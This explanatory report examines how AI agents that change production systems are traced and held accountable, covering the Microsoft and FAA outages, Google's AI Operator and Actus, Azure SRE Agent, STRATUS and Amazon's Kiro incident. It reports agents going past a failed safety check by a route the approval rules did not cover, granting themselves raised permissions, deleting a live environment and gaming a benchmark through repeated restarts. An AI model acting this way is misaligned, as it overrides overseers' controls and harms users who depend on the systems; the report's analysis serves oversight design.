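# Tracing and answering for AI decisions that change production systems

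## What must be traced before an AI system changes a live system

A production system is a live computer system that real users or operations depend on, such as a company's email service or the network that carries radar data to air traffic controllers. Engineers distinguish it from a test copy, where a mistake harms nobody. Staff constantly install updates, replace hardware, adjust settings and restart programs that are running badly. Any of these changes can cause a failure, so organisations use change management, a procedure in which one person proposes a change, another reviews and approves it, and the organisation keeps a record of it and a way to undo it.

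AI agents now do part of this work. An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal in steps by calling tools, which are programs that let it read a log file, query a database or, in some cases, change another system. An agent that looks after a production system typically starts with root cause analysis, the search for the fault that started a failure. It may then propose a repair or carry one out, depending on its autonomy level, which defines the steps it may take on its own. Anyone who relies on the system has an interest in whether somebody can establish, before the change takes effect, how the agent reached its conclusion, and in who answers for the result.

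### Two failures without AI

Changes to production systems are dangerous even when no agent is involved. Two large services failed in the same week of November 2026, and nobody has linked either failure to AI, as Roda notes in *When nobody checks the work*. In both cases, a routine change caused a problem that existing safeguards did not detect or contain.

The first failure, at Microsoft, began at 16:20 UTC on 12 November, when many customers lost access to Exchange Online, the company's hosted email service. The disruption lasted until 16:10 UTC the next day, according to the summary of Microsoft's final report in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. The fault dated from July, when Microsoft updated Windows on the network gateway servers that carry connections to Exchange Online. The update passed its load tests and ran worldwide without trouble. But *Microsoft blames its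 Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the tests had concentrated on weaker hardware with fewer processor cores, and the defect was worse on machines with many cores. When those machines were under heavy load, tasks inside a Windows process queued for the same lock until the server ran out of processing power and memory.

Three conditions then coincided. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026, final version of 20 November) lists them as planned maintenance that had reduced capacity, a shift of traffic from the Teams chat service onto the Exchange gateways, and the North American peak. Microsoft regards that combination as normal. When a server froze, the service automatically sent its traffic to the next healthy one, which froze in turn. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. The usual tools for undoing a change could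 not quickly reverse one that was months old, so engineers had to write a new update. According to the timeline in Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), they began installing it at 7:20 UTC on 13 November, fifteen hours after the failure began.

Later that day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures across the country. By about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, instability had spread through 17 of its 22 en route centres, and traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m. (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but said the stop did not directly cause all of them. Three days earlier, the agency had expanded an AI system for planning air traffic to the whole country, but officials did not connect the expansion to the stop.

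The failure began during work to replace copper lines with fibre. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's network, was installing a router, a device that passes data between networks, at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford described the job to Congress on 1 December, according to KTBB's *FAA chief says ‘bad installation’ of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). A technician had tried to install the router on 21 October and failed. He tried again on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the fibre line was keeping the router from configuring itself properly, and in Bedford's words he "forced it through". A flood of messages then spread from there across the network. Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that officials counted at least 68 earlier installations of the same device, all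 without problems, but it also cites an Associated Press report that a router in Texas had malfunctioned a few weeks before.

By then everyone involved knew who had installed which device, where and on what day, but they still disagreed about the cause. Bedford blamed a bad installation, though it called that finding preliminary. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. The router's maker insisted that its device "functioned as it was configured by the installer". Microsoft, which had the records of its own systems, also changed its explanation for the missing server capacity. In its preliminary report of 15 November, it attributed the problem to an unrelated issue the day before, and in its final report, to planned maintenance.

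### Four questions about a change

People who ask an agent's operator to explain a change may want to know what the agent did, what evidence it used, what produced its conclusion, or who authorised the change. Each question requires a different record.

The agent's actions are the easiest to establish. An action log lists the agent's tool calls with their inputs, results and times. The software that runs the tools can write this log without relying on the model's description of its own behaviour. An investigator can learn from the log that the agent restarted a service at 14:08, but not whether the restart made sense.

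To judge that, the investigator needs the evidence as it stood when the agent acted. Live measurements change and systems delete old ones, so someone has to store the readings themselves, with their sources and times. Knowing which checks the agent left out also helps. Engineers can say an agent has reached evidence closure when it has collected every observation needed to justify its diagnosis. The idea applies to people too. The technician in El Dorado did not know the state of the fibre line, which by Bedford's account was the observation that mattered.

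Finding out what produced the conclusion is much harder. Many models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, while they work towards an answer. The trace explains the answer only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the answer, and researchers have to test faithfulness by experiment. The operator has a stronger record if it keeps the model version, the instructions and the inputs, because an investigator can then run the agent again with one piece of evidence removed and see whether the diagnosis changes. The same model can give different answers to the same input, so this comparison needs many runs.

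Nirupam Samanta, writing for ISACA, an association of IT auditors, wants logs to record the inputs, decision pathways and rejected alternatives for each decision, along with the intent behind it. Most of this is sound advice, but an entry for intent is usually text that the agent has generated about itself, so an auditor should check it against the other records.

The last of the four, who authorised the change, needs a record from outside the agent. Many organisations use an approval gate, a point at which an action waits until a person or a fixed rule permits it. The gate's record should show who or what gave permission, when, and for exactly which action. Samanta gives an invented case in which auditors find that a service account held raised permissions for half an hour. They find no ticket or approval, only a log line that reads "Permission temporarily elevated to complete task." The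 line records the action and a purpose, but the agent had granted itself the permission.

### Naming the actor and holding someone to account

Attribution means naming who or what acted. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in 2007 as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A log entry can be enough for attribution, but accountability also requires somebody who can be made to appear before a forum and a body with the power to make them.

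An AI agent fits poorly into the actor's place in that relation because, although it can generate an explanation on request, it holds no post, contract or licence that a forum could take away. Petr Svoboda, founder of the software platform CodeNOW, therefore separates four roles in TechFinitive's *AI agents can make changes. They cannot own the consequences*. The actor executes the change. The delegator is the person who gave the agent authority for that class of action. The authorisation mechanism is the set of policies and controls that allowed this particular action. The accountable owner is the human role or organisational function that accepted the risk. A log line such as "scheduling-agent-17 changed the routing configuration" identifies only the actor. If the agent runs on an employee's access key, the log will show the employee's name instead of the agent's.

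The hearings on the ground stop are an example of this relation. The technician had made the change, but his superiors and their client had to explain it. Bedford had already told reporters "I am the chief accountability officer", but such a statement means little until someone can question the speaker, as Congress could. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that on 2 December Senator Tammy Duckworth told Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy that his department had to supervise contractors at every step, adding "This is part of change management", and that Duffy conceded oversight had been "not to the level we should have". His department then asked its Inspector General to investigate L3Harris over testing before deployment, the installation and the monitoring of the network. Duffy also claimed that the company had not handed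 over its network test logs, which L3Harris disputes. A forum can question an actor far better when it does not depend on that actor for the records.

How often a person should approve an agent's actions is a separate and contested question. Svoboda argues that requiring approval for every action would bring back the queue that automation was meant to remove. He proposes that people decide in advance which categories of action an agent may take and let software enforce the limits. This keeps a human owner but does less to ensure that any given change is sound. In Svoboda's opening scenario, an agent adjusts a scheduling setting, within its authority, and eight hours later staff discover that the system has been miscalculating customs tariffs. Shipments are stuck even though the process has an easily identified owner.

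### A restart, with and without its record

In an invented example, an online shop runs its checkout service as three identical copies that share the work. An AI agent sees memory use climbing on copy 2 and proposes restarting it. A restart clears the memory, which often cures the symptom but also erases data an engineer would need to find the underlying fault. It also interrupts purchases in progress and pushes work onto the other two copies. Restarts can also fail. During the Microsoft outage, waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back.

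Most of the fields below follow Svoboda's list for TechFinitive. The field for rejected alternatives comes from Samanta's advice. This report adds the fields for omitted checks and for the dry run, a trial execution that shows what an action would do without doing it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | repair-agent-07, with the versions of its model and instructions |
| Proposed action | Restart checkout service, copy 2 of 3, in production |
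| Time of proposal | 14:02 |
| Evidence | Memory on copy 2 rose from 58% to 91% between 11:00 and 14:00; copies 1 and 3 stayed at 55%; stored readings attached |
| Checks omitted | No copy of the memory contents taken |
| Diagnosis | Memory leak in the software release installed on copy 2 at 10:45 |
| Stated reasoning | Heavier traffic rejected as a cause, because all three copies received equal numbers of requests |
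| Dry run | Copies 1 and 3 would each go from 50% to 75% of their capacity |
| Way back | Nobody can undo a restart; if memory climbs again, reinstall the earlier release |
| Policy | Restart of a single copy requires approval by the engineer on duty |
| Approval | M. Okafor, engineer on duty, 14:06, for this action only |
| Accountable owner | Head of payment operations |
| Result, added later | Restarted 14:08; memory at 56% at 14:15 |

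Without the agent's identity, an investigator knows that something restarted the service but cannot say which agent did it or run the same model again. Without the proposed action, nobody can compare what Okafor approved with what the agent did. If the time of the proposal is missing, nobody can show that the agent relied on the readings, because they might date from after the decision. If the result is missing, the file contains a plan but no proof that the agent followed it.

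Deleting the evidence does more damage. The diagnosis of a leak is still on file, but Okafor has to take it on trust, and after 14:08 nobody can gather the evidence again because the restart has cleared the memory. Deleting the record of which checks the agent skipped leaves a persuasive set of readings and hides the fact that the agent never looked at the memory contents. Without the diagnosis, the reader sees high memory use and a restart, and cannot tell whether the agent had found a fault or was only treating a symptom.

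Losing the agent's stated reasoning from the trace does less harm than many readers might expect. An engineer would no longer have the agent's explanation of why it ruled out heavy traffic, but could still check the request counts and rerun the agent with different readings to see what its diagnosis depends on. If the trace kept the reasoning but lacked the readings or the model version, the engineer would have nothing to test.

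The remaining fields concern permission and responsibility. Without the dry run, no one can tell whether Okafor knew that the other two copies would run at 75% of capacity, which matters if they then failed. Without the way back, no one can tell whether Okafor knew that the restart was irreversible or had agreed to a next step. Without the policy, it is clear that Okafor agreed, but not whether Okafor had the power to. Without the approval, the rule is clear, but no one can show that the agent obeyed it. Without the accountable owner, all four questions about the change still have answers and attribution is complete, but the shop's directors or a regulator would not know whom to call in to explain why an agent was allowed to restart the checkout service at all.

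An organisation that joins such records together, and keeps them where others can check them, has an audit trail.

### Before the change and after it

The same record is more useful at 14:02 than at 14:15 because, before the restart, Okafor can still refuse it or ask the agent to save the memory contents first. This works only if something delays the restart while Okafor reads the notification, since an agent can detect a problem and act on it before a person has finished reading.

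Both November failures had such a moment. A reviewer who knew in July that Microsoft's load tests had concentrated on machines with fewer cores could have asked for another test. A rule against repeating a failed installation until its cause is known might have exposed the fault in the El Dorado line within the three weeks after 21 October. These remedies look more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time, but the facts they depend on existed before the damage occurred.

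Tracing a failure while it is happening can shorten it. The FAA's network stabilised after L3Harris blocked El Dorado and a second site in Texas, and Duffy faulted the company for taking too long to find the problem. After a failure ends, people can use a reconstruction only to assign responsibility and learn from it, and the lesson may not last. In 2009 an FAA outage delayed 820 flights, and the Transportation Department's Inspector General traced it to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, a forerunner of L3Harris. The FAA then introduced procedures to safeguard changes to its network. Seventeen years later Bedford told Congress, "I don't think those have been effective".

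## Google's agents for repairing production systems

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping live services running. Google founded the discipline more than twenty years ago and now gives part of the work to AI agents that can change production systems. The fullest account is *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, which Google published on 28 May 2026 according to the blog post *Google Published Their AI SRE Blueprint*. *AI in SRE* says that engineering organisations aim to quadruple their output of code changes with AI. Engineers could not review that many changes line by line, and more changes mean more failures to repair. In Google's design, one piece of software chooses a repair and a different one determines whether it may go ahead.

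### From an alert to a repair

Suppose a service starts returning errors in one cell, a cluster of machines that Google manages as a unit, and a monitoring system raises an alert. Before the engineer on call sees the alert, a group of agents called AI Alert spends about two minutes searching monitoring data, logs, recent changes and the map of service dependencies. The agents have read-only access. They attach their findings to the alert with links to the source data, so the engineer can check each one.

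AI Operator, the agent that can also propose and make repairs, then investigates. It follows several lines of inquiry in parallel, guided by examples of how experts handled similar incidents. It forms hypotheses about the cause, tests them against logs and the state of the machines, and can start other agents for closer analysis. The engineer can read its reasoning trace while it works, comment on any step or redirect it. Over a long incident, a model can lose the context or invent things, so Google limits how much text it handles at each step. If AI Operator cannot find the cause, or the case is outside its limits, it hands the incident to the engineer with the history of its investigation.

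Otherwise it chooses a repair. Here it might choose to drain the cell, which means telling the load balancer to send users' requests elsewhere. AI Operator cannot carry out the repair itself, so it sends a request to Actus, a separate control layer. Actus holds the list of permitted repair tools, fills in the missing details and turns the request into an exact plan.

Actus then tests the plan. It does a dry run to predict the result and how much of the system the repair could affect, confirms that the repair targets an open incident, and checks for other actions under way that might conflict. For a drain, the control layer also checks that the remaining cells have room for the extra traffic, and a global rate limit caps how fast agents can make such changes. The capacity check is meant to prevent the kind of failure that spread through Microsoft's gateways in November.

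The plan also needs a risk score that reflects current conditions, including software releases in progress, other incidents, the time of day and how much more failure the service can have before it misses its reliability target. Draining a cell may be harmless on a quiet night but dangerous when regional traffic peaks. Actus executes the plan if the risk is low and the agent has the authority. Otherwise, it asks the engineer for approval. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not explain how Actus calculates the score.

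After the drain, Actus checks whether the change took effect, and AI Operator waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears. If the alert persists, the agent investigates again and looks for a different repair.

None of these checks tests whether the diagnosis is correct. Actus can confirm that an incident is open and that the other cells can take the traffic, but the drain will not help if the fault is in a database that all the cells share. Google would learn of the mistake when the alert failed to clear.

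### Five levels of autonomy

Google grades autonomy by which parts of the job software performs. The last column of the table gives the conditions for reaching each level.

| Level | Monitor | Investigate | Approve | Execute | Direct a repair in several steps | Condition for reaching the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Software | Person | Person | Person | Person | None |
| 1, assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person | Tools for monitoring and investigation exist and engineers use them |
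| 2, partial | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person | Confidence that the agent reliably proposes correct actions, and a safe way to execute them |
| 3, high | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person | High precision and reliability in well-defined scenarios, with strong safety controls |
| 4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software | Ability to manage a changing incident from start to finish |

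The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most, because software takes over the approval. An agent must first show "sustained, statistically significant success rates" on past incidents for which people have verified the correct repair. The paper gives no threshold, sample size or period, so outsiders cannot tell how well an agent must perform. An agent is promoted only for specific scenarios, so AI Operator works at two levels, repairing minor incidents on its own and asking for approval of critical operations.

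Matt Zelesko, who leads SRE at Google, describes a more cautious practice. He says in Google's *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE* that for repairs "we definitely want a human in the loop at this point". The paper by Papapanagiotou and colleagues may describe a later stage, or the minor incidents may be too few for Zelesko to mention. The paper does not define a minor incident or give the share of repairs that run at level 3.

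An agent can also lose authority for a single request. If it requests to act at level 3 and Actus finds a high risk score or an abnormal state in production, Actus lowers the request to level 2 and sends it to an engineer. This lets engineers focus on the repairs that seem most dangerous. The score must be accurate, though, because no person reviews a bad repair that Actus has rated as safe.

In an emergency, engineers can use what Google calls a "Red Button" to pause every repair in progress, block new ones or withdraw level 3 from all agents at once. People then have to do the repairs, and they may be out of practice, especially with the complex outages that are hardest to fix. The authors call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills that cannot keep up with the growth of the systems, and want engineers to spend their time designing limits and verifying test data. When an interviewer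 raised the worry about lost practice, Zelesko replied that engineers still need to understand the infrastructure, though at a more abstract level, and that AI can help teach them.

### Agent identities and stored traces

Google's rules require each agent to have an identity separate from any person's and to receive permissions only when it needs them. If an agent used its developer's standing credentials, a single mistaken instruction could bring down services worldwide. Separate identities also let Google reserve some actions for people. Every action must be traceable to one agent and to a record that nobody can alter.

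AI Operator's execution traces go into Spanner, a Google database, and engineers use them to find errors. Google wants an agent's record to include the signals it used, the hypotheses it considered, its reasons for choosing an action and its confidence. *AI in SRE*, a companion post by Malesevic and Heiser, adds the options the agent rejected to this list. Actus keeps its own trace of what it executed.

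Papapanagiotou and colleagues believe that the two traces together make every autonomous decision "fully auditable". This is plausible for the actions, because the control layer records them itself, but the model writes the reasons, and they may not reflect why it acted.

The records also don't identify who is accountable for a repair. At level 2, an engineer approved it. At level 3, a forum might want to question the team that runs the service, the team that built AI Operator, whoever set the risk threshold or whoever promoted the agent. The paper describes how to trace an action to an agent but not which of these people answers for it.

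### Scoring proposals against verified incidents

To judge an agent, Google needs to know the right repair. A system called IRM Analyzer reconstructs what engineers did in past incidents from their chat messages, notes and commands. Google sorts the resulting labels into three grades. Simple automatic rules produce Bronze labels, human experts verify Gold labels, and software produces Silver labels whose reliability Google has measured against Gold.

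The grades matter because inaccurate labels can overstate an agent's precision, the share of its proposals that are correct. If Bronze labels mark 95 of 100 proposals as correct and experts would reject ten of those, the agent's observed precision is 95% but its true precision is 85%. Google has experts review a varied sample of incidents to estimate this gap before an agent acts in production. It also measures recall, here the share of verified repairs that the agent found.

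Every night, Google tests its agents on recent incidents. A language model grades the investigation, including the intermediate reasoning and the choice of tools. A fixed rule marks the proposed repair correct only if it matches the verified repair in every parameter, including the program and the version.

Under this rule, an agent that answers "roll back" without naming the version is wrong. Nobody can execute that answer until someone picks a version, and the choice may be difficult. When dozens of changes have followed the faulty one, returning to an old version can also remove security patches and repairs made since. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas (2026) note in *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* that a rollback may also be unsafe while a service is receiving new configuration settings.

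A match shows that the agent chose the same repair as the engineers, though perhaps for a different reason. A different repair that would also have worked counts as an error. To produce the Gold labels, software suggests what the repair was when an engineer declares an incident over, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. This saves engineers tedious work, but if they accept a suggestion without checking it, the software's guess is recorded as verified by a human.

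### What Google's numbers leave out

Google reports that two tools have reduced its mean time to mitigate, the average time until an incident stops harming users. Engineers may fix the underlying fault much later. Incident Hypothesis gives the engineer a likely cause and steps for verifying it, and cut the time by 10% in an A/B test. Investigation Dashboards collect the evidence about an incident on one screen, drawing on more than a hundred specialised checks, and cut the time by roughly 44% for the incidents they support.

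Both tools work at level 1, so an engineer decided on the repair each time, and the figures do not measure how well AI Operator repairs systems. They measure speed, and a team can become faster without choosing the right repair more often. The paper does not describe the comparison behind the 44%, so the supported incidents may have been easier. Automatic anomaly detection raised the number of findings on the dashboards by 195%, but the paper does not report how many were useful.

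The paper reports that AI Operator has run across "thousands of incidents", but not how many of these it resolved, passed to an engineer or made worse. It also gives no rate of wrong or harmful actions. It shows one case in which AI Operator misdiagnosed the cause and failed to repair the fault, after which the grading model wrote a critique and filed a request for improvements. Google scores its agents nightly and presumably has the missing figures, but a customer or regulator would have to ask the company for them.

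Microsoft has published an error figure for a similar system that repairs its cloud network. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) reports that the system resolves more than 90% of well-understood failures on its own. It acted when no action was needed in less than 5% of cases, and no customer noticed. The 5% figure does not include wrong repairs of real faults, and Malik does not state the number of cases. Microsoft's system can also reduce its agents' authority, a feature Google does not describe. Agents that fail too often on one category of incident lose the authority to act on it, and if failures rise across all categories, the whole system can switch to only giving advice.

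### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft also sells an agent for this work, Azure SRE Agent, to its Azure cloud customers. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes the agent's two modes. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change to Azure infrastructure and waits for an administrator to press Approve or Deny. In Autonomous mode, it acts immediately and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, but incident response plans default to Autonomous mode. Even in Review mode, the agent can send emails, post messages and query outside data without approval, unless the customer adds further rules.

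Microsoft advises customers to begin with Review, watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and switch to Autonomous wherever they always approve them. Google's test for level 3 is stricter, at least as written, because it compares proposals with verified repairs. Microsoft's advice relies on how often people approve proposals, which they may do without checking.

A worked example in Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* resembles the restart of the checkout service. At 3:47 a.m. the agent receives an alert about high memory use. It finds that memory has climbed for two hours to 94% with no recent software installation, and it recalls that a restart resolved a similar problem in January. It proposes a restart and, after approval, reports that memory is at 42% and the incident is resolved. The evidence makes the restart reasonable, but the agent does not diagnose what filled the memory,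 and if the same fault caused both problems, it is still present after the restart.

The audit trail for such a repair records the agent's identity, the exact action, the time, the diagnosis or condition that prompted it, and the result. Microsoft lists no field for omitted checks. The agent has its own identity, but if it lacks a permission, an administrator can let it repeat the command with the administrator's credentials, and the result then includes the administrator's name. This links the exception to a person, but it mixes the agent's identity with the administrator's, and Google insists on separating the two. According to Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent*, customers have been able to preview governing the product with Entra Agent ID, an identity service for agents, since November 2026.

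*Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (Mehta, 2026) describes a run in which Microsoft's agent was supposed to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine, a software-based computer that runs on shared hardware. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent should have stopped, but it matched the situation to an earlier one in which the shutdown had been safe, and went ahead by a route that the approval rules did not cover. It had permission to shut machines down but had not reached evidence closure. Mehta wrote in August that every change now required a person's approval, although Microsoft's documentation still offers Autonomous mode.

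The successes of Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent are no easier to count than those of Google's agents. Microsoft reported in March 2026 that the agent had "mitigated" more than 35,000 incidents within the company, and in April that it had handled the same number autonomously. FORSMILE's *Microsoftの運用AI「Azure SRE Agent」* (2026) points out that Microsoft did not define autonomous handling, so the total may include incidents that the agent only investigated.

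### STRATUS and the right to try again

An agent might need less supervision if software could reverse the agent's mistakes. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *STRATUS*, a research system based on this idea, at the University of Illinois, Tsinghua University and IBM. It has separate agents for detecting a failure, diagnosing it, repairing it and undoing a repair. Only the repair and undo agents can change the system, and they never do so at the same time.

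Before a repair, STRATUS saves the state of the system and calculates its severity:

μ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

In this formula, |A| is the number of active alerts in state s, |V| the number of broken service guarantees and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each number contributes to the severity, and a complete outage has infinite severity. The repair agent may then run up to 20 commands. STRATUS keeps the change if the severity has not risen. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the saved state.

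In one example, moving work off a machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, a faulty software image raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, and STRATUS returns it to 15. The paper includes a proof that, between repairs, the severity never exceeds its initial value. The proof assumes that undo restores the saved state exactly. It also excludes the states in the middle of a repair, so users in the second example would still have experienced severities of 24 and 30.

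Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark that plants faults in emulated cloud systems. Running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it solved nine. It solved two when limited to one attempt. It solved only three when it could retry without undoing failed repairs, since each one tended to leave a worse starting point for the next. Today's models are much stronger, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison still shows how much the undo contributed because every run used the same model.

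STRATUS did worse at finding root causes, succeeding 34.6% of the time on 26 other AIOpsLab problems that tested this. Chen and colleagues do not regard this as an obstacle, because an engineer can move work off a faulty machine without knowing which part has failed.

On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved half of the 18 repair problems, but in eight problems it exploited a flaw in the test. The planted fault disappeared when the affected program restarted, so the agent tended to restart one program after another until the problem went away. According to the STRATUS paper, this may fail in reality, where a wrong setting or broken hardware would remain after a restart.

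### Whether limits and reversibility can replace an explanation

Engineers often act before they understand a problem. At Google, they first try to stop the harm to users, and Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe a fixed set of repairs for doing so, such as draining traffic, restarting a program or adding capacity. In their simulated outage, an AI assistant proposes a restart and the engineer approves it. The restart does little harm, but it doesn't fix the problem. The assistant then finds that other programs in the same cell are healthy, examines the service's recent changes and identifies an error in its configuration, a diagnosis needed to end the outage.

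For a first attempt of this kind, limits and an undo can serve much of the same purpose as an explanation, provided that the undo is complete. Often it is incomplete, as with the restart of the checkout service. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a rollback may not cover an application's own data or its interactions with outside systems. STRATUS therefore refuses or replaces commands that it cannot reverse, for example by moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it. Azure SRE Agent blocks all deletions, and Google's tools carry labels such as "reversible" and "destructive".

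The harm must also show up in the measurements soon enough. In Svoboda's scenario of the miscalculated customs tariffs, if every server had stayed healthy and no alert had fired, STRATUS would have found no increase in severity and kept the change. Microsoft's July update did no visible harm for four months. Its defect appeared only under heavy load, so a dry run would probably have missed it.

Limits work before the damage occurs. A capacity check can stop a dangerous drain even if the agent has misdiagnosed the fault. But many harmful actions fall within an agent's limits, as the shutdown of the virtual machine did. A forum also can't learn from limits or an undo why the agent acted. They can show that the damage was small, which may satisfy a customer whose service was slow for a minute but not one whose data the agent destroyed.

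Microsoft is building a guard that would require evidence before an agent acts. Software outside the agent's reasoning would score each proposed change by the operation, its target and whether the evidence is current and corroborated. It would let low-risk changes proceed and send changes that lack evidence or affect a critical target to a person. Such a guard would probably have stopped the shutdown after the third check, even without access to the agent's reasoning.

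## The AWS interruption of December 2025 and the dispute over its cause

In mid-December 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, lost access in part of mainland China to Cost Explorer, which shows them what they spend on AWS. An Amazon engineer had been working with Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025 and also sells. The engineer's role gave broader permissions than Amazon expected. Amazon accepts all of this but denies that its AI caused the interruption. Because Amazon built the agent, employed the engineer and ran the service, it holds nearly all the evidence.

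### The two accounts

The Financial Times first reported the story on 19 February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises their account. Engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", the computing resources and settings on which a service runs. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Several employees also described a second outage, involving another Amazon coding tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

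Amazon replied the next day in a public post, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption had affected one service in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customer had enquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

The accounts of the December event conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon also neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

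The accounts conflict more sharply over the second outage. Amazon's post called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But the Financial Times had already reported that Amazon acknowledged a second incident and said it had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the incident had happened outside AWS, in another part of Amazon. So a second incident did occur, and the dispute is about which part of the company it belonged to.

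Most of the coverage retells the same Financial Times article, sometimes inaccurately, so the amount of it adds little evidence. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* attributes both incidents to Kiro. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor calls Kiro's changes "unauthorized" (*Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool*, 2026), although the newspaper's sources said that engineers had allowed them.

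### What the access fault explains

If Kiro did delete the environment, the misconfigured role explains why AWS's systems accepted the command, but not why the agent chose it from the many that such a role permits. The engineer's instructions may have been vague, or the agent may have mistaken the production system for a test copy, where deleting and rebuilding is often a sensible way to fix a fault. In either case, a narrower role would have prevented the damage, but the agent would still have made the wrong choice.

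A similar accident has been explained more fully. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to remove, and it erased the live one. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He wrote afterwards that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it both make and execute the changes. This was user error too, but Grigorev's account explains how the mistake led to the deletion, while Amazon has explained only why its agent was able to act.

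The cloud economist Corey Quinn (2026) writes in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Kiro carried out a teardown and replacement in CloudFormation, an AWS tool that builds infrastructure from a written description. He cites no source for this. If this is right, the agent may not have set out to delete anything, because CloudFormation responds to some edits of the description by replacing a component instead of modifying it. A dry run could have revealed the replacement in advance.

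Amazon's defence also leaves open whether a person saw the command. According to AWS in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action, and users configure what it may do without asking. So either somebody had changed the default or the engineer approved the deletion. In the first case, Amazon would have to explain why staff could switch off the prompt on a production system. In the second, it would matter whether the prompt made clear that the command would take down a live service.

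### Whether any tool could have done it

Amazon also argued that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action", and called AI's involvement a coincidence. The first claim is true as far as permissions are concerned, because an engineer with the same role could have typed the same command, or a badly written script could have issued it.

But the argument shows only that a person could have made this mistake, not that a person was as likely to make it. Whether the AI's involvement was a coincidence depends on how often Kiro chooses a destructive repair, compared with engineers who face the same fault with the same permissions. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no comparison. CodeRabbit, a code review firm, examined 470 proposed changes to open-source software and found about 1.7 times as many issues in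 AI-written code as in human code, according to Nolan. This outside evidence is only loosely relevant, because the study measured the quality of code rather than the choice of a repair in a live system.

The comparison with other tools also weakens Amazon's position. Two months earlier, a 15-hour AWS outage had disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services, and Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. When conventional software takes a harmful action, engineers ask what was wrong with the software as well as who gave it access. Amazon could ask the same questions about Kiro and still hold the engineer responsible.

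### How an agent inherits an exemption

The Financial Times reported that a change of this kind normally needed a second person's approval. In December the engineer did not need it, and Amazon treated Kiro as an extension of the engineer, with the same permissions.

When an agent works this way, its commands reach the production system under the engineer's role. The access software checks whether that role is allowed to delete the environment. If so, the command goes through, whether the engineer or the agent wrote it.

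The bypass required both a role that was exempt from the approval rule and an agent that inherited the exemption. If the engineer's role had required a second approval, Kiro's command would have had to wait for one too. An organisation might reasonably exempt an experienced engineer, who at least reads a command before running it. But if an agent writes a command and runs it without asking, nobody reads it first, although the rule was meant to involve two people.

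Giving broad permissions to an agent is also riskier than giving them to a person, because people rarely use everything they have access to. Brent Ellis, an analyst at the research company Forrester, says in Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) that human operators understand what they should not do, whereas an AI "will use whatever resources it has access to" to reach its goal. A separate identity for each agent, which Google requires, would let Amazon forbid an agent to delete an environment while still letting the engineer delete it.

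### What mandatory peer review repairs

After the interruption, AWS introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", staff training and other safeguards it did not describe. The Decoder finds these measures hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim of simple user error. They are compatible, because peer review also catches human mistakes. But by adding the review requirement, AWS in effect admitted that one person's mistake should not have been able to interrupt the service.

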